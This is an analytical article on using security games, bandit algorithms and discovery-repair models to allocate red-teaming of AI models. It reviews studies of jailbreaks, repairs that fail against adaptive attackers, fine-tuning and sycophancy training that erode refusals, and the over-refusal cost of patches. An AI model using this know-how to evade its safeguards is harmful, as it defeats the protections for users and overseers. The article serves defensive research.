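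The calculation for ARMOR is the easiest to check. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, assumes that ARMOR let the airport use two teams where it had needed four, with no change in risk. This saves about $3.03 million a year, including overtime. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000, so about 95% of the benefit comes from the staffing assumption. Nobody measured whether two teams gave the same protection as four. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Taylor and colleagues' account, in which the airport ran more checkpoints after it started using ARMOR. The saving may be relative to the modeled cost of the same protection without ARMOR, rather than to what the airport had actually been spending.

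The estimated benefit of IRIS depends almost entirely on how one values security. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, argue that analysts who assume rationality can value a relative increase in security without knowing its absolute level. They acknowledge large uncertainties about how much the risk fell. If assuming rationality means assuming that the government gets its money's worth from air marshals, some economists would disagree. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated that the air marshal service as a whole is worth its cost only if there would otherwise be more than two successful attacks a year. A better schedule could still improve a service that costs too much, but an estimate that the improvement is worth hundreds of millions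 is much less reliable.

The other study that Kim and colleagues cite for the savings, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), estimates the combined net benefit of ten research products at a median of $385 million, with a range from $54 million to $877 million. Only about a sixth of the median comes from ARMOR and PROTECT, and most comes from a model that predicts coastal flooding.

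More recent work on PROTECT has surveyed its users. Byrd, Maya and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects*, developed a five-to-ten-minute questionnaire that asks users to estimate how much a product has improved on the old way of working. The answers can show whether officers find the schedules useful, which affects whether they keep following them, but not whether a port has become harder to attack.

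The record is good evidence that security games can produce unpredictable schedules that large agencies are willing to use for years, but weak evidence that the schedules prevented attacks. This is mainly because terrorist attacks are rare and deterrence is nearly impossible to observe.

### What carries over to AI testing

Like these agencies, AI developers have too few expert staff and face attackers who can study the defences before choosing where to strike. When discussing training data audits, Kim and colleagues call the Stackelberg assumption conservative, because a plan that works when attackers know part of it should also work when they know less. The assumption is not conservative for testing before release, however, because attackers who probe the released model can learn more than the plan's probabilities.

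The biggest difference is the list of targets. Los Angeles airport has eight terminals, and the Coast Guard divided Boston's port into nine patrol areas. AI models have an open-ended range of uses, and a new model may have a dangerous skill that nobody thought to list. The designers of the Coast Guard system first tried to plan routes between individual sites, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs, so they grouped nearby sites into areas. A developer can likewise group jailbreaks into attack families, but has no map to show which ones are similar. If the developer groups them badly, it will learn little about the rest of a family from testing one jailbreak.

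Like AI developers, airport police did not know the payoffs for their targets, and the developers of ARMOR obtained them by interviewing experts. Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. In one test, however, they multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four, and the strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. An AI developer could test its own estimates the same way, but would have to do so more often, because the value of a jailbreak falls as other tools catch up.

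PROTECT's model of the attacker was also largely guesswork. It assumes that attackers usually choose better targets but sometimes make mistakes, and a single number, λ, controls how often. When λ is zero the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker approaches perfect rationality. An et al. (2013), in *Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System*, had no attack data from which to estimate λ. Coast Guard experts suggested considering a broad range, so the designers chose 0.5 to 4 and used 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range. In games with paid volunteers, planning for imperfect attackers beat planning for perfectly rational ones under all seven sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The volunteers could see the defender's exact probabilities and every payoff, which real jailbreakers cannot.

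Earlier security games offer partial answers to two of the difficulties that Kim and colleagues name. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes GUARDS, a system for airport security staff that handles hundreds of kinds of security activity. A similar model could give each kind of reviewer a different effectiveness in each domain, though someone would still have to measure it. The paper also describes a game in which an attacker chooses a route through a city and police place checkpoints on its roads. A multi-step jailbreak could similarly be modelled as a path through several harmless-looking requests, with reviewers placed where many paths cross. Such games are much harder to solve on large networks.

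AI developers have one big advantage over airport police because people attack their systems all the time. Taylor and colleagues contrast physical security with fraud detection, where companies have plenty of data on known attacks, can often tell afterwards which cases they misjudged, and can try several defences on live data. Jailbreaking is closer to fraud in these respects, although a developer may never learn about a jailbreak that its filters missed. Developers also routinely red-team unreleased models, whereas simulated attacks on an airport can endanger the people taking part.

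### A game that decides which prompts to check

Researchers have built at least one system that uses game theory to allocate safety checks for a language model. Huang, Meng and Jia (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems*, consider a service in which users' prompts pass through small local servers before reaching a large model in the cloud. Each local server has a detector that can block malicious prompts, but checking every prompt would slow the service down, so the server has to choose which ones to check.

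The proposal models the problem as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know who they are facing and update their beliefs as evidence comes in. The server compares each prompt with a database of known harmless and malicious ones and combines the result with its recent detections. It then estimates how many prompts are worth checking by raising the count one at a time until the extra cost passes a threshold. Finally, it solves a linear program to decide which prompts to check.

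Huang and colleagues tested the system with three local servers, a seven-billion-parameter model in the cloud and 20 users, four of them malicious. Compared with no checking, it reduced the average delay per token (a word or piece of a word) by about 16% for harmless users, and the use of graphics processors and their memory by about 18% each. It also did better than checking every prompt. The savings arise because a blocked prompt never reaches the large model.

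These results measure efficiency and provide little evidence about adaptive jailbreakers. The server's objective counts delay and computation, but not the harm done by a jailbreak that gets through. The malicious users in the experiment sent harmful or harmless prompts at random and did not look for prompts that the server was unlikely to check. The solution is also a Nash equilibrium, so the defender does not commit first. Even a server that checked everything would miss some attacks, since the detector caught only 84% of the jailbreaks in one of the test sets. The results show that a game can allocate checks quickly enough for a live service, but not whether it would make the service safer.

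### Quotas and bandits

Developers could also divide their testing without solving a game, most simply by giving each domain a quota in proportion to its risk. A common formula for risk multiplies the threat (how likely an attack is), the vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and the consequence (how much harm it would do). Taylor and colleagues report several criticisms of this formula, including that its inputs are subjective and that it doesn't account for attackers who adapt.

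The three-family example from the previous section shows how much adaptation can matter. The losses were 6 for hacking, 3 for fraud and 2 for drugs, with one tester to divide among them. If all three are equally vulnerable, and 80% of last year's attacks were on fraud and 10% on each of the others, the formula puts 75% of the effort into fraud, 19% into hacking and 6% into drugs. An attacker who notices will switch to hacking, and the developer's expected loss will be about 4.9, compared with 2 under the game's allocation and 4 under an equal split.

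Still, quotas are easy to explain, require no estimate of what attackers want, and can ensure that no domain goes untested. A developer can also ensure this within a game by setting a minimum for each domain. In the same example, requiring at least 10% coverage of every family raises the expected loss from 2 to 2.2. But if the loss from drugs turns out to be 2.5, the developer loses 2.25 with the minimum and 2.5 without it. The extra 0.2 in expected loss seems reasonable in exchange for some protection against a bad estimate.

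Another option is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds must balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others. In red-teaming, each attack family is a machine and each successful jailbreak is a payout. One standard rule scores each family by its observed success rate plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of attempts and n is the number made with that family. The next attempt uses the family with the highest score.

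Suppose testers have made 1,000 attempts across several families. They made 400 of these on fraud and 20 succeeded, so fraud scores 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.24. They made only ten on biology and none succeeded, but biology scores 1.18 because the testers know so little about it. If attempts on biology keep failing, the rule will still rank it above fraud until it has had about 250 attempts. A small team of biologists can't make that many attempts, though an automated attacker easily can.

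Bandit algorithms don't require the attacker's payoffs, and they use results from the model the developer is about to release. But they are slow to detect rare failures. If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 3,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A bandit that counts every success equally will also direct more testing to families with many minor failures, so the developer has to weight successes by how much harm they would do. After a repair, a family's average still includes attempts made before it, so some versions give recent results more weight.

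With those adjustments, a bandit may come close to the game's solution. If the developer repairs each weakness soon after testers find it, the bandit keeps moving testing to whichever family currently looks most harmful. The worked example was solved in much the same way, by always adding coverage to the family with the highest expected loss. The resemblance is closest in zero-sum games. When attackers have goals other than maximizing the developer's loss, a bandit that weights successes by harm can direct testing to families that few attackers care about. The game can avoid this only if the developer has a fair idea of what attackers want.

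The methods can also be combined. A game could divide expert time among the harm domains, and a bandit could choose which attack techniques to try within each one. This fits Kim and colleagues' separation between assigning reviewers and deciding how they test. To compare the methods, a developer could give each the same number of testing hours on a separate copy of an unreleased model and fix what the testers found. New red-teamers would then attack all the copies, choosing their own domains. The most useful measure would be how much harm they could do in the domains they chose, since a method can find many jailbreaks and still miss the worst one.

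## What red-teaming coverage buys

In the games so far, a covered target is a protected one. This makes sense for an airport checkpoint, which a guard protects by standing there. Red-teaming protects a model against an attack family only if testers find the model's weaknesses to it, the developer's repairs work, and later updates leave those repairs intact. An hour of red-teaming therefore provides only a chance of protection, and a developer needs a rough estimate of that chance before deciding which attack family to test.

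### Discovery, repair and retention

Majumdar and Chavan model red-teaming as a series of rounds. At the start of each round, the current defences stop some possible attacks and leave the others open. During the round, testers find some of the open attacks and the developer closes them. Because an AI model's answers vary between attempts, a developer might count an attack as closed once its success rate falls below a chosen threshold.

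Their first theorem assumes three conditions. In each round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding any given open attack, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Before the next round, the developer closes every attack the testers found. No later update reopens a closed attack.

Under these conditions, an attack has a probability of at most 1 − ε of staying open through one round, and at most (1 − ε)^t of staying open through t rounds. With N attacks, the probability that at least one is still open can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. If T is the number of rounds it takes to close every attack, then

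P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the testers eventually finish with probability one. The proof does not require the rounds to be independent. Testers can change their priorities as they go, as long as their chance of finding each open attack never drops below ε.

### How many rounds it takes

Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and testers have a 1% chance of finding each open one in any round. Under a slightly looser version of the bound, ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to close them all with probability 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, that is 991 rounds, compared with 986 under the original bound. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, so the work may well finish sooner.

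The number of attacks matters much less than how hard they are to find. With a million attacks instead of 1,000, the guarantee rises only to 1,682 rounds. With 1,000 attacks and a 0.1% chance of finding each, it rises to 9,904. In practice, having more attacks often makes each one harder to find, because a fixed amount of testing leaves less for each.

Repairs that cover a whole family of attacks save a lot of time. If there are 20 families, one repair closes each, and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding a way into each open family, then 600 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that all 20 are closed. The saving can be much larger when testers try attacks at random. If each of the 20 families contains 50 attacks and testers try one of the 1,000 attacks each round, closing the attacks one at a time would take about 7,485 rounds on average, compared with about 72 if every discovery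 led to a repair of the whole family.

The theorem also covers repairs that sometimes fail. If a repair closes its family only half the time, the chance of closing an open family falls from 1% to 0.5% per round, and the guarantee for 20 families doubles to 1,199 rounds. This still assumes that a failed repair doesn't damage earlier ones.

Repairs that don't last are a bigger problem. Suppose updates give each closed family a 0.1% chance of reopening in any round, independently of the others. In the long run, each family is closed about 91% of the time, but all 20 are closed at the same time only 15% of the time. More rounds of testing at the same rate will not raise that figure, so the developer has to find weaknesses faster or make repairs last longer.

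### When new attacks keep appearing

The first theorem assumes a fixed set of attacks. If the attack surface keeps growing, Majumdar and Chavan prove that testers still eventually close each attack, provided that the chance of finding it doesn't fall to zero, but they may never have all of them closed at once. For example, if there are infinitely many attacks and the developer closes the first in round one, the second in round two, and so on, every attack is eventually closed, but some are still open after any given round.

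A steady flow of new attacks has a similar effect. If ten appear each round and testers have a 1% chance of finding each one in each round, an attack stays open for 100 rounds on average, so typically about 1,000 are open at once. Doubling the chance of discovery would halve that number.

How quickly testers find a weakness also depends on their expertise. Suppose only biologists can spot a particular weakness, and they have a 10% chance of finding it in each round they test. If they do 2% of the testing rounds, the overall chance is 0.2% per round, and it takes about 1,500 rounds to find the weakness with 95% confidence. Giving the biologists 4% of the rounds would cut this to about 750. More automated testing would not help if the tools could not detect the weakness.

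Testers can also pay less attention to an attack over time. If their chance of finding it in round t falls as 1/t, they are still certain to find it eventually, but if the chance falls as 1/t² from the second round on, they have a 50% chance of never finding it. A developer that moves on to newer models can therefore leave an old weakness open permanently, even if it never formally ends testing for that weakness.

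### What an extra round is worth

Under these formulas, testing a family also has diminishing returns. With a 1% chance per round of finding and fixing a family's weakness, 100 rounds give 63% coverage, 200 give 87%, and 300 give 95%. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, each additional fraction of a tester added the same amount of coverage.

The difference changes the best allocation. Suppose the developer has 100 rounds to divide among the same three families, with losses of 6 for hacking, 3 for fraud and 2 for illegal drugs. The earlier split of two-thirds on hacking and one-third on fraud would leave an expected loss of 3.06 on hacking. If all 100 rounds went to hacking, the attacker would turn to fraud and the developer would lose 3, which is slightly better. The best split is about 84 rounds on hacking and 16 on fraud, with an expected loss of 2.58.

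As before, the developer keeps adding effort to whichever family has the highest expected loss, but now needs to know how quickly testing reduces that loss as well as how large it is. In a zero-sum game, a serious threat that testing barely reduces may still deserve most of the budget, because the attacker will choose whichever family still has the highest expected loss.

### How much discovery and repair to buy

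A developer also has to decide how much to spend overall, and on what. Majumdar and Chavan model this decision as a Stackelberg game about a single vulnerability. The developer commits to two rates. The discovery rate, m, is how quickly its testers find and fix the vulnerability before anyone exploits it, and the repair rate, μ, is how quickly it ends an attack that has begun. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching.

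The two sides then race to find the vulnerability. Each unit of the attacker's effort adds r to its discovery rate, so it wins with probability ra/(ra + m). If it wins, it can use the vulnerability for an average time of 1/μ, and gains v per unit of time. Each unit of effort costs c_A. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A a.

At first, a small amount of effort brings the attacker vr/(mμ) per unit, and further effort brings in less. If even the first unit isn't worth its cost, the attacker does not search at all. This happens when

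mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

Below that threshold, the attacker adds effort until another unit would bring no net gain. The probability of a compromise is then 1 − √(mμ/θ). For example, if θ is 4 and both rates are 1, the probability is 50%. Doubling either rate lowers it to 29%, and doubling both deters the attacker. Faster repair helps even before an attack because it makes a successful jailbreak less valuable.

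Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. In the paper's numerical example, both rates start at 1, θ is 4, and the developer loses 8 for each unit of time that the system is compromised. The best investment then depends on the cost of raising each rate by one unit:

| Cost of discovery and repair | Best investment |
|---|---|
| Discovery at least 2 and repair at least 6 | Nothing beyond the existing rates |
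| Discovery at most 1, or repair at most 0.25 | Enough to deter the attacker |
| Other combinations | More discovery, more repair or both, while attacks continue |

When discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the developer should buy some of each, raising m to 1.089 and μ to 1.633. This lowers the probability of a compromise from 1/2 to 1/3 and the expected compromise time from 0.5 to 0.204. Investment and expected losses total about 3.03, compared with 4 if the developer buys nothing and 3.43 if it pays for full deterrence.

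Majumdar and Chavan chose these parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from attack data, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. If repair becomes a little cheaper in this example, the developer should buy more repair and less discovery. The probability of a compromise stays at 1/3, but each compromise ends sooner. In another example, attacks are very cheap, and the best plan puts all the extra money into repair. Its total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if the developer can invest only in discovery. Automated jailbreaking makes searching cheaper, so developers may increasingly face very cheap attacks.

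The investment problem is convex, so if no small change can improve an allocation, that allocation is the best one overall. Standard software can therefore solve the problem reliably, unlike the combinatorial problem of choosing among overlapping test suites.

Two of the game's assumptions limit its use for red-teaming. The first is that harm grows with the time an attacker has access, which fits a long extortion campaign better than a request for instructions to make a biological weapon. A single answer to that request may do the harm, so fast repair is worth much less. The second is that human and automated testing are interchangeable ways to raise m, which implies that the developer should buy whichever is cheaper per unit of discovery. But a developer with many different vulnerabilities may need both, because some attacks are very hard for one kind of tester to find.

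### Whether repairs reach related attacks

The 600-round guarantee assumes that one repair can block a whole family of jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (2024), an early test of this idea, gave defences a few examples of a new jailbreak and measured how well they blocked others. It reports that attacks succeeded less often as the defences were given more examples. This included variants unlike those examples, though protection against these variants was usually weaker.

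In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested repairs against specific jailbreaks and their variants. They collected jailbreaks that had worked on particular open models and wrote a procedure that generates 19 harmful variants of each, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. They tried four repair methods that steer a model's internal activity towards refusal. The four main models refused between 18% and 40% of the original prompts and variants before repair, and between 59% and 96% afterwards, depending on the model and method.

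That is a large improvement, but it does not block the whole family of jailbreaks. A repair that blocks 90% of a jailbreak and its variants still leaves two of the 20 prompts working, and an attacker needs only one. The variants were also fixed rewordings, and an attacker who adapts to the repair could find better ones.

Results from a larger commercial model show the same gap between fixing one attack and fixing its whole family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak that automated testing found before release. It succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after further repairs. However, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers could see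 the safeguards' exact policies and live feedback, so attackers without that access would probably need longer.

A perfect score on the attacks that prompted a repair is weak evidence that the repair will stop attackers who adapt to it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that a lightweight patch cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks on one model from 100% to zero. This shows that the patch can stop known methods, but the test did not include an attacker who had studied the patch.

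*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) ran that kind of test on ordinary software. AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one case, a repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found a way around it. The rounds belonged to continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials. Jailbreakers also can't normally read a company's safeguards. The result therefore suggests that repairs may fail when attackers can inspect them, but it is a poor estimate of how often jailbreak repairs fail.

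Other defences may generalise better. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared a detector continually retrained on recent traffic with a monitor that tries to separate the adversarial part of a prompt from the rest. The monitor caught about four times as many attacks of a kind new to both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted automated attackers better than earlier models did, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. This is encouraging evidence that training can protect against more than known prompts, though OpenAI's searches for new techniques still found jailbreaks that needed fixing.

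A developer should therefore estimate how much of a family each repair blocks. One way is to keep some testers and attack methods away from the repair team, then use them to attack the repaired model. If half of those attacks still succeed, counting the family as covered would seriously overstate the benefit of the testing.

### Whether repairs survive later updates

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, can weaken safeguards even when the examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples. More than 52% of attacks in a standard test then succeeded, even when the researchers had chosen examples that conflicted little with the earlier safety training.

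Training a model to please its users can have a similar effect. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) measured how often models refused 296 harmful requests that came with praise, expressions of trust or other social pressure. After training that made the models more sycophantic, the refusal rate fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest of three models and by 25.3 and 27.7 points in the two larger ones. A developer that retested only the plain versions of the requests could easily miss this drop.

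Better performance in other areas can hide a loss of safety. *SPQR* (2025) found that when people adapted image generators to new uses, harmful outputs returned while image quality often held steady or improved. Tests at release would not detect this loss because it happens later, during adaptation.

The losses vary a lot among published models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public variants of two small open models with the official versions. The eight variants in the Llama group scored 4.9 points lower on safety on average, while the Qwen group showed no average drop. The Llama sample included some deliberately unsafe variants and the original base model, which had never received the official version's safety training. Without that base model, the average drop is about 3.1 points. One variant was safer than the official version.

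Some of this damage may be preventable or reversible. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a form of forgetting and adapts methods that help models learn new tasks without losing old abilities. Han and Takahashi instead made a small patch from the official model and applied it to all of that model's variants. In the Llama group, the patch raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss, with little change in general ability or unnecessary refusals. The side effects were worse in the Qwen group, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands adaptive attackers.

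Most of these experiments used small open models, which anyone can modify. A company that runs its own model controls the updates and can repeat old tests after each one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a policy for all the jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and the system card published two days later reported no material regressions on the ones it checked. A company's model can still lose resistance between releases. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to automated attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain was lost at the next point release. Each version was also weak against different kinds of request, so a testing plan based on the previous version could have focused on the wrong ones.

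Jailbreaks that rarely succeed are slow to find, and checking that they are still fixed also takes many attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that a jailbreak's success rate is below 1% takes 299 failed attempts in a row, so rechecking 1,000 old jailbreaks takes about 300,000 attempts after every update. Automated tools can run these checks, but this uses computing power that could otherwise go towards finding new attacks.

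Outsiders sometimes can't verify a repair. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. An allocation model should not count a jailbreak family as fully covered when its repair hasn't been verified.

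### What repairs cost harmless users

The simplest way to block a family of jailbreaks is to refuse anything that resembles them. To test whether models do this, Canesse and colleagues generated ten harmless prompts similar to each jailbreak. Half kept the structure of the original request and half reused its alarming words. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Repair method | Qwen 3B: harmful refused | Qwen 3B: harmless not refused | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless not refused |
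|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 98.6% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 95.6% | 66.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

AST, which pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, blocked most harmful variants but made Gemma refuse more than 70% of the harmless neighbours. AdaSteer blocked about as many harmful requests on that model and refused far fewer harmless ones, so the trade-off depends heavily on the method. CAST lowered Gemma's score on a general knowledge test by only half a point but raised its refusal rate on harmless neighbours by 22 percentage points, so someone relying on such a test can easily miss the added refusals.

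OpenAI's recent models have moved in both directions on this trade-off. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but the safety score on the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. With GPT-6 Astra, the safety score rose to 99.8%, while the figure for harmless requests fell to 97.8%.

SecureBio, an outside group, found a sharper change when it tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%, which a biologist would probably notice. OpenAI reports that on its broader tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones, so better safety training doesn't always mean blocking more harmless requests.

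The investment game counts the cost of discovery and repair and the harm from attacks, but not the legitimate work that repairs block. Including that loss could change the best allocation. A repair for hacking jailbreaks that also blocks defensive security work may be worth less than a narrower repair for fraud, even if hacking is the more dangerous family.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest a practical check for both retention and unnecessary refusals. The developer keeps one growing list of attacks that its filter must block and another of harmless requests that it must allow, and accepts an update only if it passes every case on both. They built a small version of this check in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. A filter that refuses everything would fail the check, but passing guarantees correct behavior only on the listed cases. Extending the guarantee to a whole family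 would require a precise definition of what belongs to it, which is hard to write for something as varied as human language.

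## Which allocation problems can be solved exactly

With one tester and three attack families, a few lines of algebra gave the best allocation. Ten interchangeable testers can be placed across 30 families in about 30 million ways, and a linear program with a variable for each placement would be unwieldy. Whether a computer can avoid listing every placement depends mainly on how many families one tester can cover at a time. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out which versions of the problem are NP-hard and which have a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

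| What one tester can cover | Interchangeable testers | Testers with different skills |
|---|---|---|
| One family | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Two families, one from each of two groups | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any two families | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more families | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hardness results hold even for zero-sum games. The table covers games in which the attacker strikes one family and a tester who can run a suite can also run any part of it.

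### One family per tester

Suppose the developer in the worked example hires a second tester. The losses are still 6 for hacking, 3 for fraud and 2 for drugs. The first tester can work on any family, but the second knows nothing about hacking and can work only on fraud or drugs.

Each variable in the compact linear program is the probability of assigning a particular tester to a particular family that the tester can take. The probabilities for each tester must add up to at most 1, and so must those for each family. If the game is not zero-sum, the developer solves one such program per family, adding the constraint that the attacker prefers that family to the others. With ten testers with different skills and 30 families, each program needs at most 300 variables, although there could be about 100 trillion ways to assign the testers.

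In the example, the best coverage is 5/6 for hacking, 2/3 for fraud and 1/2 for drugs, which reduces the expected loss on each family to 1. The first tester takes hacking with probability 5/6 and fraud with probability 1/6, and the second takes fraud or drugs with probability 1/2 each.

These probabilities are not yet a plan. If the testers drew lots separately, both would land on fraud one time in twelve. Fraud's coverage would then be 7/12 instead of 2/3, and an attacker who chose it would cost the developer 1.25. The two draws have to be coordinated, and the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that this is possible. It applies to any table of probabilities whose rows and columns each add up to at most 1. Every such table is a weighted average of rosters in which no tester has two families and no family has two testers. Here the rosters are:

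| Probability | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Hacking | Fraud |
| 1/3 | Hacking | Drugs |
| 1/6 | Fraud | Drugs |

An algorithm can find them by removing one roster at a time. It picks a roster whose assignments all have some probability left, gives it as much weight as the remaining probabilities allow, subtracts that weight from them and repeats. The first roster here gets a weight of 1/2, which uses up all of the second tester's probability on fraud. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) shows that a zero-sum game with n targets never needs more than n + 1 allocations in the lottery, so 31 rosters are enough for 30 families.

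Testers may also differ in skill at the same work. If the second tester would find and fix only 60% of the fraud weaknesses, a one-half chance of assigning that tester to fraud counts as 0.3 coverage. The program stays linear because no roster puts two testers on one family.

When the testers are interchangeable, the linear program is unnecessary. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) surveys the algorithms for this case, and the fastest take time roughly proportional to the number of families. ORIGAMI, one of the earlier algorithms, works much like the method used on the worked example.

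### Suites that cover two families

Air marshals are the standard example of a resource that covers two targets, since each marshal's schedule pairs an outbound flight with an inbound one. A red-teaming suite might similarly pair one attack technique with one harm domain. If the testers are interchangeable, the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem still turns the probabilities into rosters.

The linear program can fail once suites may pair any two families. Take six families in two groups of three, with a suite for every pair within a group, and three testers. The linear program gives each of the six suites a probability of 1/2, which appears to cover every family completely. But covering a whole group takes two suites, so three testers can cover at most five families. Korzhyk and colleagues still solve this case in polynomial time by returning to the huge program with a variable for every allocation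 and generating only the parts they need, finding each with a matching algorithm.

No such method is known when testers also differ in which pairs they can take. Suppose there are four families, hacking, fraud, drugs and weapons, each with a loss of 4. One tester can run a suite on hacking and fraud or one on drugs and weapons. The other can run hacking and weapons, or fraud and drugs. Whichever suites they run, the two overlap on one family, so together they cover only three of the four. The linear program does not account for this overlap. It again gives each suite a probability of 1/2, and because every family is in two suites, each family's coverage adds up to 1 and the expected loss comes out as zero. The best plan the testers can actually carry out picks each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, which leaves each family untested a quarter of the time and gives an expected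 loss of 1.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) observes that researchers often solve only for the coverage probabilities and hope that some real schedule can achieve them. A developer that made this error here would believe its model was fully protected.

In an example this small, the developer can list all four combinations. But the general problem is NP-hard, which Korzhyk's doctoral thesis, *Security Games* (2013), proves by turning any logical formula into a game. The developer can cover every family in the game exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Each variable becomes a ring of families that either of two teams of testers can cover. One team can run every other suite around the ring, and the other can run the suites in between. There are just enough testers to cover everything, so any overlap leaves a gap somewhere.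 One team must therefore cover the whole ring, which leaves the other free, and the free team determines whether the variable counts as true or false. The free testers can run an extra suite for each clause of the formula, but only if their value satisfies that clause. A formula with three variables and three clauses becomes a game with 36 families and 18 testers.

### Suites that cover three or more

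When each suite covers three families, the problem is NP-hard even if every tester can run every suite. Suppose there are 30 families and ten testers. The testers can cover every family only if there are ten available suites that do not overlap. Deciding whether ten such suites exist is known to be NP-hard, and solving the game would answer that question, because the developer can reduce its expected loss to zero only if they exist.

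This result covers suites of any shape, but many sets of suites make the problem much easier. If no two suites overlap, for instance, the developer can treat each one as a single large target. The table sorts problems only by size, so it doesn't show which larger suites are easy.

### One question that settles the difficulty

Xu replaces the case-by-case analysis with a single test. In the defender's best-response problem, each attack family has a weight, and the goal is to find the feasible allocation that covers the greatest total weight. Xu proves that, for any fixed set of feasible allocations, this problem can be solved in polynomial time exactly when zero-sum security games over those allocations can. The same equivalence holds for finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when the payoffs are not zero-sum, and for finding the best or worst Nash equilibrium for the defender.

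One half of the proof uses a best-response algorithm to solve the game. In the two-tester example, suppose the algorithm starts with a single roster, which puts the first tester on hacking and the second on fraud. The attacker would choose drugs, for a loss of 2. The best response to that attack moves the second tester to drugs, so the algorithm adds this roster. The best lottery over the two rosters has an expected loss of 1.2, and the attacker's best strategy against them is to choose fraud with probability 2/5 and drugs with probability 3/5. Each family's weight is its probability times its loss, which is 1.2 for fraud, 1.2 for drugs and zero for hacking. The best response is now to put the first tester on fraud and the second on drugs. Adding this third roster lowers the expected loss to 1. The attacker's strategy now gives all three families the same weight, and no roster can cover more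 than two of them, so the search ends because no other roster would do better.

The computer needed only a way to find the best response to each attack, not a list of every roster. Repeating this step could in principle take a very long time, so the proof instead uses the ellipsoid method, which needs only a polynomial number of best responses.

The other half of the proof uses games to solve the best-response problem. To find out whether any lottery can cover each family i with probability at least x_i, a developer can set up a zero-sum game in which it receives 1/x_i if the attacked family is covered and nothing otherwise. Covering family i with probability x_i yields an expected payoff of 1 when that family is attacked, so the value of the game is at least 1 if and only if the coverage is achievable. In the example with four families, the game for full coverage has a value of 3/4, so full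 coverage is impossible. By a classical result in optimisation, a method that reliably answers such yes-or-no questions can also be used to maximise any weighted total of the coverages. A single definite allocation always achieves the maximum, and that allocation is the best response.

The theorem implies that the difficulty depends on which allocations are feasible. Payoffs that are not zero-sum make the computation longer, but they cannot turn an easy set of allocations into a hard one. A developer can therefore judge how hard its own problem is by asking how hard it would be to choose the best testing plan if the weights were given.

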